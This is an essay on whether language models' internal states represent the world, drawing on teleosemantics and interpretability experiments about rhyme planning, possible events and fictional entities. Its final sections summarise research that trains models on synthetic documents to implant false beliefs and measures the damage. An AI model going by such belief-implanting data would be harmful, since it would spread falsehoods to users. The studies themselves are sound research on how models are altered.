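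Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can also give a model a temporary function. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words, each paired with the numerical code for that colour on a screen, and it then did well at producing codes for other colour words. The colours determined which answers were right. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research that likens this kind of processing to a training procedure. But the model's weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so this is a less convincing case of selection than training is.

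### A town on the wrong side of the river

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies teleosemantics to the same kinds of training but concludes that a pre-trained model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together. It argues that fine-tuning, the further training that includes people's ratings, then redirects them towards human beliefs.

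The two readings differ over cases where people are wrong. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the locations of places from language models' activations. In a hypothetical model, one number in the activations rises with latitude, so it is higher for Oslo than for Rome. An imaginary town, Ostley, lies ten kilometres north of a river, but an old map put it ten kilometres south of the river, and every later book and website copied the map. When the model processes "Ostley", the number has the value for a town south of the river, and the model writes that Ostley is south of the river. The people who rate this answer look Ostley up and approve.

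On Coelho Mollo and Millière's reading, the number's function is to track where towns are, so it misrepresents Ostley. On the conference paper's reading, the number is correct both before and after fine-tuning. Before, it represents how "Ostley" occurs among other words, and afterwards it represents where people believe Ostley is. Both readings fit the same activation, output and training.

Teleosemanticists had a similar dispute about whether a frog's state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Papineau could point out that a frog gets no food from a pellet. But the model's false answer about Ostley gets a high score, and the true answer would have gotten a low one. Training rewards answers that match the raters' beliefs, even when those beliefs are false.

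One reply is that the same is true of a child at school. A teacher who trusts the map will mark "south" as correct, yet the child who learns this has a false belief about Ostley, not a true belief about the teacher. But the child has also learned about places by walking around them, and if she sets off for Ostley she will end up on the wrong side of the river. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, emphasizes this kind of difference, arguing that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that had to feed and flee, whereas a language model gets its connection with the world from human raters. Arai and Tsugawa likewise say that truths about the world reach a language model only through people, who can easily distort them.

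A better reply is that people's beliefs about where Ostley is are about Ostley. If the number represents that people believe Ostley to be south of the river, then Ostley is part of what it represents, and the model's states are about more than text. Raters approve of answers about cookery too, but this number varies with where people think towns are, which counts against a critic who could say that it represents only what raters will approve of. So the conference paper seems right that ratings select for agreement with what people believe, but the model's states can still be about the world.

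Other kinds of training depend less on anyone's beliefs. If developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a test, a program that fails gets no reward, even if everyone expected it to work. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer models that control robots and learn from images, movements and instructions together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot bring about a certain result. Attaching a finished language model to a robot would not be enough, because the robot's successes and failures would not change the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. The number for Ostley could track some mixture of latitude, climate and local language that is useful for prediction.

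On all these readings, content depends on how a model got its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. Like Swampman, it would have no states about anything, though a little training would begin to change that. They also imagine a model that has had only pre-training but happens to have the same weights as one that has also had preference training. The two models would give the same answers, and nobody could tell them apart by examining their weights, but the model with only pre-training would lack any content that depends on preference training.

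### Maps inside a model

Williams looks for content in the way a system's states are related to one another. On a map of Europe, the distances between dots match the distances between cities. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. It exists if we can pair each internal state *a* with an outside thing *f*(*a*) so that, for any two states *a* and *b*,

$$R(a,b) \iff S\bigl(f(a),f(b)\bigr),$$

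where *R* is a relation between states and *S* is a relation between things. For example, a model might have the numbers 6.0, 4.2 and 3.0 for Oslo, Rome and Cairo, whose latitudes are about 60, 42 and 30 degrees. Here *R* is having a higher number and *S* is being further north.

But such matches are easy to find. The same three numbers match the ages of three sisters who are 60, 42 and 30. In Williams's example, distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a far galaxy, but the frog's states would not be about asteroids. Williams therefore requires that a system *exploit* the match. The relations between its states must affect what it does, and it must succeed because those relations match the relations between the things.

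Rats may use a match of this kind. Cells in the hippocampus, a part of the rat's brain, are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how mammals plan a route, the rat uses the connections between these cells to find the shortest way to its goal.

There is some evidence that relations between states affect what language models do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model completed a text asking for the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu", though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model works out the step from France to Paris and then takes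 the same step from Poland.

Whether a model succeeds because of a match depends on what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard the news. "Warsaw" would then be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks a model's training decides which task it has. Pre-training alone gives a model the task of predicting text, while preference training can give it the task of answering correctly, because raters reject some answers for being false. But if developers retrained the model the week of the move, raters who hadn't heard the news would still reward "Warsaw". So Williams's example raises the same problem as Ostley.

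A model whose only task is prediction could still use an accurate map of the world. To continue a text by somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce likely mistakes. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, so the pattern of word use differs from the pattern of capitals. Williams proposes a test in which researchers adjust a model's activations to fit one pattern or the other more closely. If the model predicted text better when its activations fitted the real capitals, it would seem to be relying on a map of the world.

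In a similar experiment in 2023, Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country each city is in. Shifting the activations closer to those values helped only a little. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't compare these effects with the effects of making the activations fit a pattern of word use. The models had also only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view the right measure was how well they predicted text, not whether their answers were true. Even the full test could not distinguish between where cities are and where well-informed people believe they are, because the two match almost everywhere.

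### Whether the printed words mean anything

What a model's states are about is a separate question from what its sentences mean. The "Platform 4" printed on a ticket is meaningful, but the machine that printed it has no thoughts about platforms. Conversely, a model might have states about the world even if it printed gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's sentences have no literal meaning. They hold that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. (They could presumably allow that a ticket means something, since somebody intended the machine to print those words, but nobody plans the particular sentences a chatbot prints.)

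Their simplest case is the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is actually sports equipment, and they would take her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that she has said something false, so what she had in mind seems to determine what she said. Similarly, whether "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy 130 cm tall depends on whether the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds or with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to every word, because any string of letters could have meant something else. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada, and a speaker has to follow one set of conventions or the other.

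They don't require anyone to think about conventions while talking. An intention can be implicit, and Sita implicitly intends to say that there is a flying animal in the window if her thought that there is one explains her words.

They give several reasons to deny that language models have even implicit intentions. A model's tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network indicates that its vectors stand for language. And because the model is trained only to predict tokens, that is the most it could intend to do.

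The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. Later layers combine this vector with those of the surrounding words, so "bat" produces one activation in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. These activations might do for the model what Sita's two concepts do for her. The claim about proteins seems to prove too much, since nothing in the firing of a nerve cell shows whether it has to do with language or smell.

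The claim about predicting tokens is stronger, but Coelho Mollo and Millière, as well as Williams, give reasons to doubt it. If they are right, a model could have a state about flying bats that causes it to print "bat". The model would then seem to meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own condition for an implicit intention. So this argument about what a model's outputs mean depends on an answer to what its states are about, even though the two questions are separate.

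Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from chatbots' output. This is consistent with their argument, since people also learn about the weather from barometers, which don't speak a language.

### Borrowing a name

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) that a word can get its meaning from its history. In one example, Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model gets the name in the same way, because its training text consists of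 words that people have used to refer to things, not mere shapes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Kripke gave the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. That person got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but isn't using it to talk about him. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a general intention to belong to a community of speakers could be enough, and that they know of no clear argument that a model can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this general intention might determine which language someone is speaking, but not what a word like "bat" means on a given occasion.

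In Kripke's example, a speaker who decides to name a pet aardvark "Napoleon" breaks the chain of borrowing that links the name to the emperor. This doesn't show that continuing a chain requires a decision, and a model that prints "Napoleon" in a sentence about Waterloo has not renamed anything. It is harder to say which chain the model continues when a name has several. "Paris" names a city in France, a city in Texas and a prince of Troy. If a model's activation for "Paris" differs between these uses, and the differences come from texts about the two cities and the prince, then the origin of the activation could determine which chain the word belongs to.

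Grindrod doubts that training gives a model's states functions directed at particular things in the world, but looks for the meaning of its sentences in the language they belong to. On Millikan's theory, words have functions too. People go on using "rain" because it has helped them tell one another about rain, and each new use copies earlier ones. The word "rain" in a model's output also copies earlier uses, so it can have the same function whatever is happening inside the model. If the wind blew sand into the shape of the word, the sand would have no such function, because it would not be a copy. This plausibly explains why a model's sentences can be true or false, but it applies equally to a photocopier's sentences, so it doesn't show that any of the model's activations are about rain.

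### A chain that ends in a story

The chain for "Peano" goes back to a man, while the chain for "Pegasus" goes back through poems and pictures to Greek storytellers, not to an actual winged horse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the inheritance view in terms of a word's extension, the set of things the word applies to. "Pegasus" has an empty extension, and so does "Vulcan" as the name of the supposed planet. If a speaker inherits only a name's extension, then people and language models alike inherit nothing with either name.

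But the name "Pegasus" goes back to a myth and "Vulcan" to Le Verrier's calculations. The philosopher Keith Donnellan suggested in the 1970s that a name fails to refer if its history ends in what he called a block, such as the invention of a story. On this view, a speaker who learns an empty name still joins a particular chain of uses. This offers an answer to Crane's question of what makes it true that two people are thinking of the same non-existent thing. Two people are both talking about Pegasus if their uses of the name go back to the same myth. The view also distinguishes Vulcan the planet from Vulcan the Roman god. However, a speaker can't learn from the chain alone that Pegasus had wings and must get that from a description.

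A text-only model is hardly at a disadvantage with Pegasus, because nobody has ever seen him and everyone who knows about him learned from words and pictures. But Ava has seen horses and wings, while the model has only been trained on text about them.

Preference training would probably not make a state be about a winged horse. Raters approve of the sentence "Pegasus had wings" because he has wings in the myth, so a state that helps the model to print this sentence has the function of tracking the myth, which exists, and not an absent horse. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's reading, this makes the state quite unlike the number for Ostley, which has the function of tracking a real town's position. On the conference paper's reading, the two are more alike, since fine-tuning directs both towards what people believe, whether about a town or a story.

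Thinking of a winged horse differs from knowing what a myth says about one. Ava can imagine Pegasus landing on the roof of her house, which no Greek storyteller described. To represent this scene, a model would have to combine its states for Pegasus, landing and roofs into a single state that represents something absent from both the myth and its training text.

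## What experiments find in language models about future, possible and fictional things

If a language model writes a sentence about Pegasus landing on Ava's roof, researchers can't tell from the sentence whether the model had an internal state for the whole scene or just picked one likely word after another. They have to examine its activations to find out. Several groups have done this for words a model has not yet written, events that could not happen, and people and companies that do not exist.

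### Reading an activation and changing it

To build a probe that predicts rhymes from activations, researchers run a model on the first lines of many poems, save the activation at the end of each line, and record which rhyming word the model goes on to write. They then fit a formula that scores every possible word by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. If *h* is the activation, the probe's probabilities are

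$$\operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where *W* contains the weights, *b* contains a constant for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probe also works on new lines, and does better than guessing common words, the activation carries information about the coming rhyme, at least on Scarantino's looser definition.

The model may not use this information, in which case changing it wouldn't affect the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to print the next one.

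In an intervention, researchers change an activation and see whether the model behaves differently. In patching, they copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In steering, they add a list of numbers to an activation, such as the average difference between activations for lines that end in "-ain" and lines that end in "-ick". They can also suppress a feature, a component of the activation that a second network has learned to pick out and that tends to be active for one topic, such as accountancy. If the output changes in the expected way, and copying in an unrelated activation doesn't have the same effect, the state helps to produce that output. A probe can show that a state carries information, but researchers need interventions to find out what the state does, which also matters to functionalists, and how the rest of the system uses it, which matters to Millikan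 and Papineau.

Neither method tests for consciousness. Researchers can check a probe for rhymes against the rhymes a model writes, but they have no similar check for a probe for consciousness, because there is no model that everyone agrees is conscious.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" suits "rabbit" but not "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote "green" even though it didn't rhyme.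 Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who retell the result in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, whose activations outsiders cannot examine.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed something between that token and the later word, and removed the later word. No feature passed this test. The features for "habit" made a difference only when the model was about to write "habit". Gemma's line rhymes just as Haiku's does, so we can't tell from the finished poem whether a model planned it.

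The same small model did sometimes plan when it wrote programs. In one task it had to write code to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is numbered 1 because numbering starts at 0. When the model was about to output a comma, a feature for the "1" that came several tokens later was already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other tasks, and sometimes at other points in the same task, they found only improvisation.

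Maar and colleagues tested 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Using ten rhyme sounds, they steered each model towards a new rhyme by changing its activation at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. If "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", the model should often choose an "-ight" word even without the first line. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, and for most models steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues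 conclude that models of all these sizes plan, but that the small ones plan more weakly.

But in most of these models, the steering worked only at the last word of the first line. The model has already read that word, so the steering may change its record of how the line ended rather than a representation of a later word. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

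In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked at this difference directly in 14 models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. They fitted probes to 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than a probe at the next token. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore carried more information than usual about a later word when they had to rhyme.

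Ma and Rui then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and copied in activations from a run where the line ended in "fear". In one test of this kind, the model continued "and hoped that" with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one place.

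| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break carried readable information about the rhyme but had almost no effect on it. These models could get the sound directly from "fright", so the copy at the line break was unnecessary. Gemma-3-27B did use the copy. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Patching those five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching the whole activation at the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. All these figures are rough because they rest on five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B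 and the other models is very large.

Hanna and Ameisen found little long-range planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. The larger ones typically began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Towards the end of the line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and caused the model to retrieve the sound it needed from the first line. Steering the first line's rhyme features towards a new rhyme made these models produce it about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't make it any easier to complete. This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found some preparation even in small models. Both results may be right if the earlier words make the rhyme only slightly easier to complete. Maar and colleagues averaged over 1,000 lines for each rhyme, which could reveal an effect too weak to appear in Hanna and Ameisen's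 comparison.

Planning was clearer over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. When the researchers set the features for "accountant" to zero, models that had been right became less likely to choose "an". When they multiplied those features by five in models that had been wrong, "an" became much more likely. Boosting random features didn't help. In similar tests on counting, a smaller model could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so it didn't use the answer to choose the verb.

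Size seems to help models plan, but it isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-70B lacks the state that the smaller Gemma-3-27B uses at the line break. All the open models in these rhyming experiments are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so a failure to find planning in them is weak evidence that the leading models don't plan.

### Whether a planned word is a thought about the future

The "rabbit" state arose before the model wrote the word, and when Lindsey's group suppressed the state, the model never wrote "rabbit". The state also affected the words in between, making them suit "rabbit" and not "habit". On Millikan's theory, it looks like a directing state, similar to the plan to paint a door green. Functionalists can point to Hanna and Ameisen, who report that the features for a planned word seem to represent that word in general, not only when the model is planning. The same state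 can therefore contribute both to reading about accountants and to preparing to mention one, much as the robot with three doors could put the same code into different memories.

A sceptic can answer that the future event here is the model's own output, which the state helps to cause. An alarm clock set for seven also has a physical state that makes its bell ring at seven, and moving the dial changes when it rings. If the dial is about seven o'clock, that is only because people made it so. The comparison is fair for a model that merely stores a rhyme until the end of the line, but less fair for Haiku. Its "rabbit" state influenced the whole line, whereas a clock does nothing overnight to prepare for the bell. Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B is probably the strongest example of rhyme planning. Patching its activations at the line break changes the rhyme, and when Maar and colleagues steered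 it there, their measures of planning were close to those from steering at the last word.

Even so, a planned "rabbit" is a much easier case than Ava's expectation of rain on Tuesday. The model can carry out its plan by writing the word, whereas Ava can't make it rain and may be wrong. The model's state may also be about the word "rabbit" rather than the animal, depending on whether any of the model's states are about the world.

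These results raise a further difficulty for teleosemantics. During pre-training, a model only predicts the next token of lines that people have already written, so the reason pre-training preserved a "rabbit" state can't be that the state led the model to write "rabbit". The reason may be that people who end a line with "rabbit" choose earlier words to fit it, so a guess about the ending helps to predict those words. The state's function would then be to represent how a human writer's line ends, although it acts as a plan when the model writes its own lines.

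Later training that rewards a model's own answers could give the state the function of producing the word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may put more pressure on models to plan. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on planning than versions with only pre-training, and Nainani and colleagues found that this further training improved plans that already existed. These results fit the suggestion, but none of the experiments shows which effects caused training to preserve a particular state.

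### Paths not taken

A robot choosing a route needs some way to represent routes it doesn't take. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for something similar in small networks they had trained to find paths. Each prompt listed the connections between numbered points in random order. Two paths were correct, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and the model had to print one. The researchers also chose a decoy, an incorrect path that shared no points with the correct ones.

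They asked whether the model's activations before it began its answer carried information about the correct path it didn't print. To make this measurable, they trained another network to sort the activations into a limited number of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then counted how often each activation code *a* occurred with each path code *b*, and calculated

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

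This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it grows as each becomes more useful for predicting the other. For paths of four points, the activations of a model trained in the usual way carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. For paths of six points, the ratio was about 1.5. The model got 92% of the shorter paths right, compared with 60% of the longer ones. A version trained to predict several tokens at once got 85% of the longer paths right, and its ratio for them was about 1.8.

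The unused path is an example of something merely possible, because the model could have printed it but did not. On Scarantino's definition, the activations carry information about it. But the prompt already lists that path's connections, so the activations might simply retain part of the prompt. The comparison with a decoy makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, so the model may not have used the information, just as Llama did not use the information about the rhyme at its line break. A functionalist would want to change the state for the unused path, for instance to make the path seem shorter, and see whether the model then chose it.

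### Cleaning a car and cleaning a cloud

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 language models internally distinguish between probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. "Chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable because it doesn't make sense.

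They took pairs of sentences that differed in only one of these respects and recorded the model's activation at the final full stop. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, then averaged the differences to get a direction they called a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along that direction. They compared this method with three others: the probability the model gives to the whole sentence, the main directions in which its activations vary, and random directions.

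In models with at least two billion weights, the new method matched or beat the others for every distinction that could be tested on new collections of sentences. The impossible sentences in the original pairs broke physical laws, but the method also worked on other kinds of impossibility, including biological ones such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings." It could also tell "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. The results were much worse in smaller models.

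People don't always agree about what is possible, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how people would vote. They fitted a formula that predicted the share of votes from a sentence's position along three of these directions, then tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, where each sentence began "Someone is about to".

| Event | People who said it was possible | Prediction from activations | Prediction from sentence probability |
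|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The activations predict people's judgements much better than sentence probability does, and they give intermediate values where people disagree. However, they overestimate how many people would think that someone could stay awake for five years. Across three sets of human judgements, predictions from the modal difference vectors were consistently closer to people's answers than those from the other methods.

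Nobody has ever cleaned a cloud, so no such event caused the model's state. Cleaning is common and clouds are real, so the low value for "clean a cloud" must depend on how the words combine. The pair about the teacher and the laptop shows that word order matters, not just which words occur together. This supports the functionalist's view that a system can represent an absent thing by combining states for existing ones. But the experiment measures only how the model classifies the combination, and doesn't show that the model has separate states for cleaning and for clouds.

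A sceptic can say that the method still only detects patterns of words, so the state carries information about a kind of sentence and not about what could happen. The method does better than sentence probability, which rules out that simple statistic as the explanation, but the activations may record subtler ones, such as which kinds of noun usually follow "clean". The order in which the distinctions develop also fits this suspicion. As models grow or train for longer, they first separate nonsense from everything else, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that they may do this by learning which verbs go with which nouns. They separate improbable events from impossible ones last.

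Researchers could test this by putting the sentence in a story with different laws of nature. If fire were cold in the story, a model that represents what is possible there should treat chilling a drink with fire as possible and chilling it with boiling water as impossible. Fixed associations between words would not change so neatly. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that steering with their vectors changes what a model writes. That makes it less likely that the states have no effect on the model's output, but a state that only tracks kinds of sentence could affect the output too.

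According to teleosemantics, what these states represent depends on what training preserved them for. Different words follow in a news report and a fairy tale, so telling the two apart would help a model predict the next word even if it had no grasp of physical laws.

### Harry Potter and tavoxidine

Neither Harry Potter nor tavoxidine exists, but a language model has learned thousands of facts about Harry Potter, including that he is a character in novels. Researchers made up the name "tavoxidine" for a test. A model may call tavoxidine fictional only because it has no facts about it, just as someone might guess that a village they have never heard of was invented.

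Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured both cases. They gave models texts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. If *p*(*e*) is the resulting probability that a thing *e* is real, averaged over several wordings, then

$$\text{separation} = \text{average } p(e) \text{ for real things} - \text{average } p(e) \text{ for unreal things}.$$

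Real things included Princess Diana and penicillin, known fictions included the Millennium Falcon, and invented names included Orrenhaus Labs. A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that couldn't tell them apart would score 0.

Nutter and colleagues studied how well this ability survives training on synthetic documents that describe false things as true, a common research technique. They compared two methods. One trains the finished model directly. The other, which they call grafting, trains an earlier version that has had only pre-training, then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished model.

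| Model | Real minus known fiction | Real minus invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 50.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 81.2 | 66.1 |

Direct training made the models treat many of the tested names as real, even though the names were unrelated to the training documents. In Qwen3-14B, the probability that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%.

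They also fitted probes to activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to statements that various things exist. For the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probe scores averaged about 76% for real things and 45% for invented ones. The gap was much larger in the model's answers, perhaps partly because it had to answer "real" or "fictional" and couldn't answer "I don't know". A score of 45% could mean that the model has no view about tavoxidine, not that it represents tavoxidine as unreal. This interpretation is tentative, because probe scores aren't exact measures of confidence.

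After direct training, the model's answers gave unreal things a higher probability of being real. But in the probes, the main change was a fall in the score for real things, from 76% to 60%, while the score for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. So the answers and the probes don't seem to measure the same thing, and there may be no single state that represents whether something exists.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each time stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then gave it the same test, with 24 real things and 24 unreal ones of each kind, such as Hogwarts and the invented Ondari River. The model kept most of its ability to tell them apart, whereas models trained on documents about a single false fact, without the marked prompt, lost it.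 Nutter and colleagues likewise found that adding a tag to every training document removed much of the damage. A model can apparently learn to go along with false claims in a marked context while still telling real things from unreal ones elsewhere, somewhat as people do when they read a novel.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated middle-layer activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared more often when they gave the original model a false fact than when they gave it no fact. After the special training, a false fact in the marked part of the prompt looked much like a true one. This is some evidence of a state that marks a claim as false, rather than a mere lack of information about it. But the evidence concerns false claims, not fictional things, and comes from reading activations without changing them.

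Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, interprets activations by subtracting one from another and translating the difference into words. In a model called Phi-2, subtracting the activation for "The cold dog was" from the one for "The hot dog was" gives words that include "fried" and "crispy". Tuomi also applies the method to real and fictional things, to see what a model retrieves for each. If subtracting the activation for an invented mountain from the one for Everest left words to do with the Himalayas, this would show that the model had facts about Everest, but not that it represented the other mountain as invented. The words are also an unreliable guide to content. Tuomi found that five networks that differed only in their random starting weights drew the same distinction, but the ten words that best expressed it hardly overlapped between networks.

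### What the word "fictional" does inside a model

A model's answers about well-known fictional characters are better evidence that it represents something as unreal than its answers about invented names. The unmodified Qwen3-14B has learned many facts about Harry Potter but gives only a 1% chance that he is real, so ignorance doesn't explain its answer. It treats Princess Diana differently, though people have written many stories about her too. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had one state about Harry Potter and another that marked him as fictional.

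The deflationary explanation is that "fictional" is just another word that often appears near "Harry Potter", like "wizard", so the model could learn to print it without representing anything as non-existent. Direct training on documents that had nothing to do with Harry Potter changed the model's answer, which shows that the answer isn't a fixed label for each name. But this doesn't show that the answer is more than a label, since the training may just have made the model more likely to answer "real" to any such question.

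A functionalist would distinguish between a belief that something is fictional and a mere label by looking at their effects. If Ava learns that a school is fictional, she stops expecting to find it on a map, but she can still say who its headmaster is in the story. Researchers could look for the state that makes a model answer "fictional" and change it for Hogwarts alone. If the model then gave directions to Hogwarts, advised parents on how to apply and still described the headmaster correctly, the state would have much of the role of a belief that Hogwarts doesn't exist. The state would be only a label if nothing changed except the model's answer to "real or fictional?"

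Even a successful result would leave teleosemantic theories with Ostley's problem that the state might track only what people say exists. People correctly say that Harry Potter is fictional, so Vulcan would be a better test. Texts from the 1860s often describe Vulcan as a planet, while modern texts describe it as a mistake. A model trained only on the older texts would probably treat it as real, and researchers could then give the model the observations that counted against the planet, without the astronomers' conclusions. If the model's state for Vulcan changed from real to unreal, and its answers about Mercury changed to match, the state would depend on evidence about the sky and not only on what people wrote about Vulcan.
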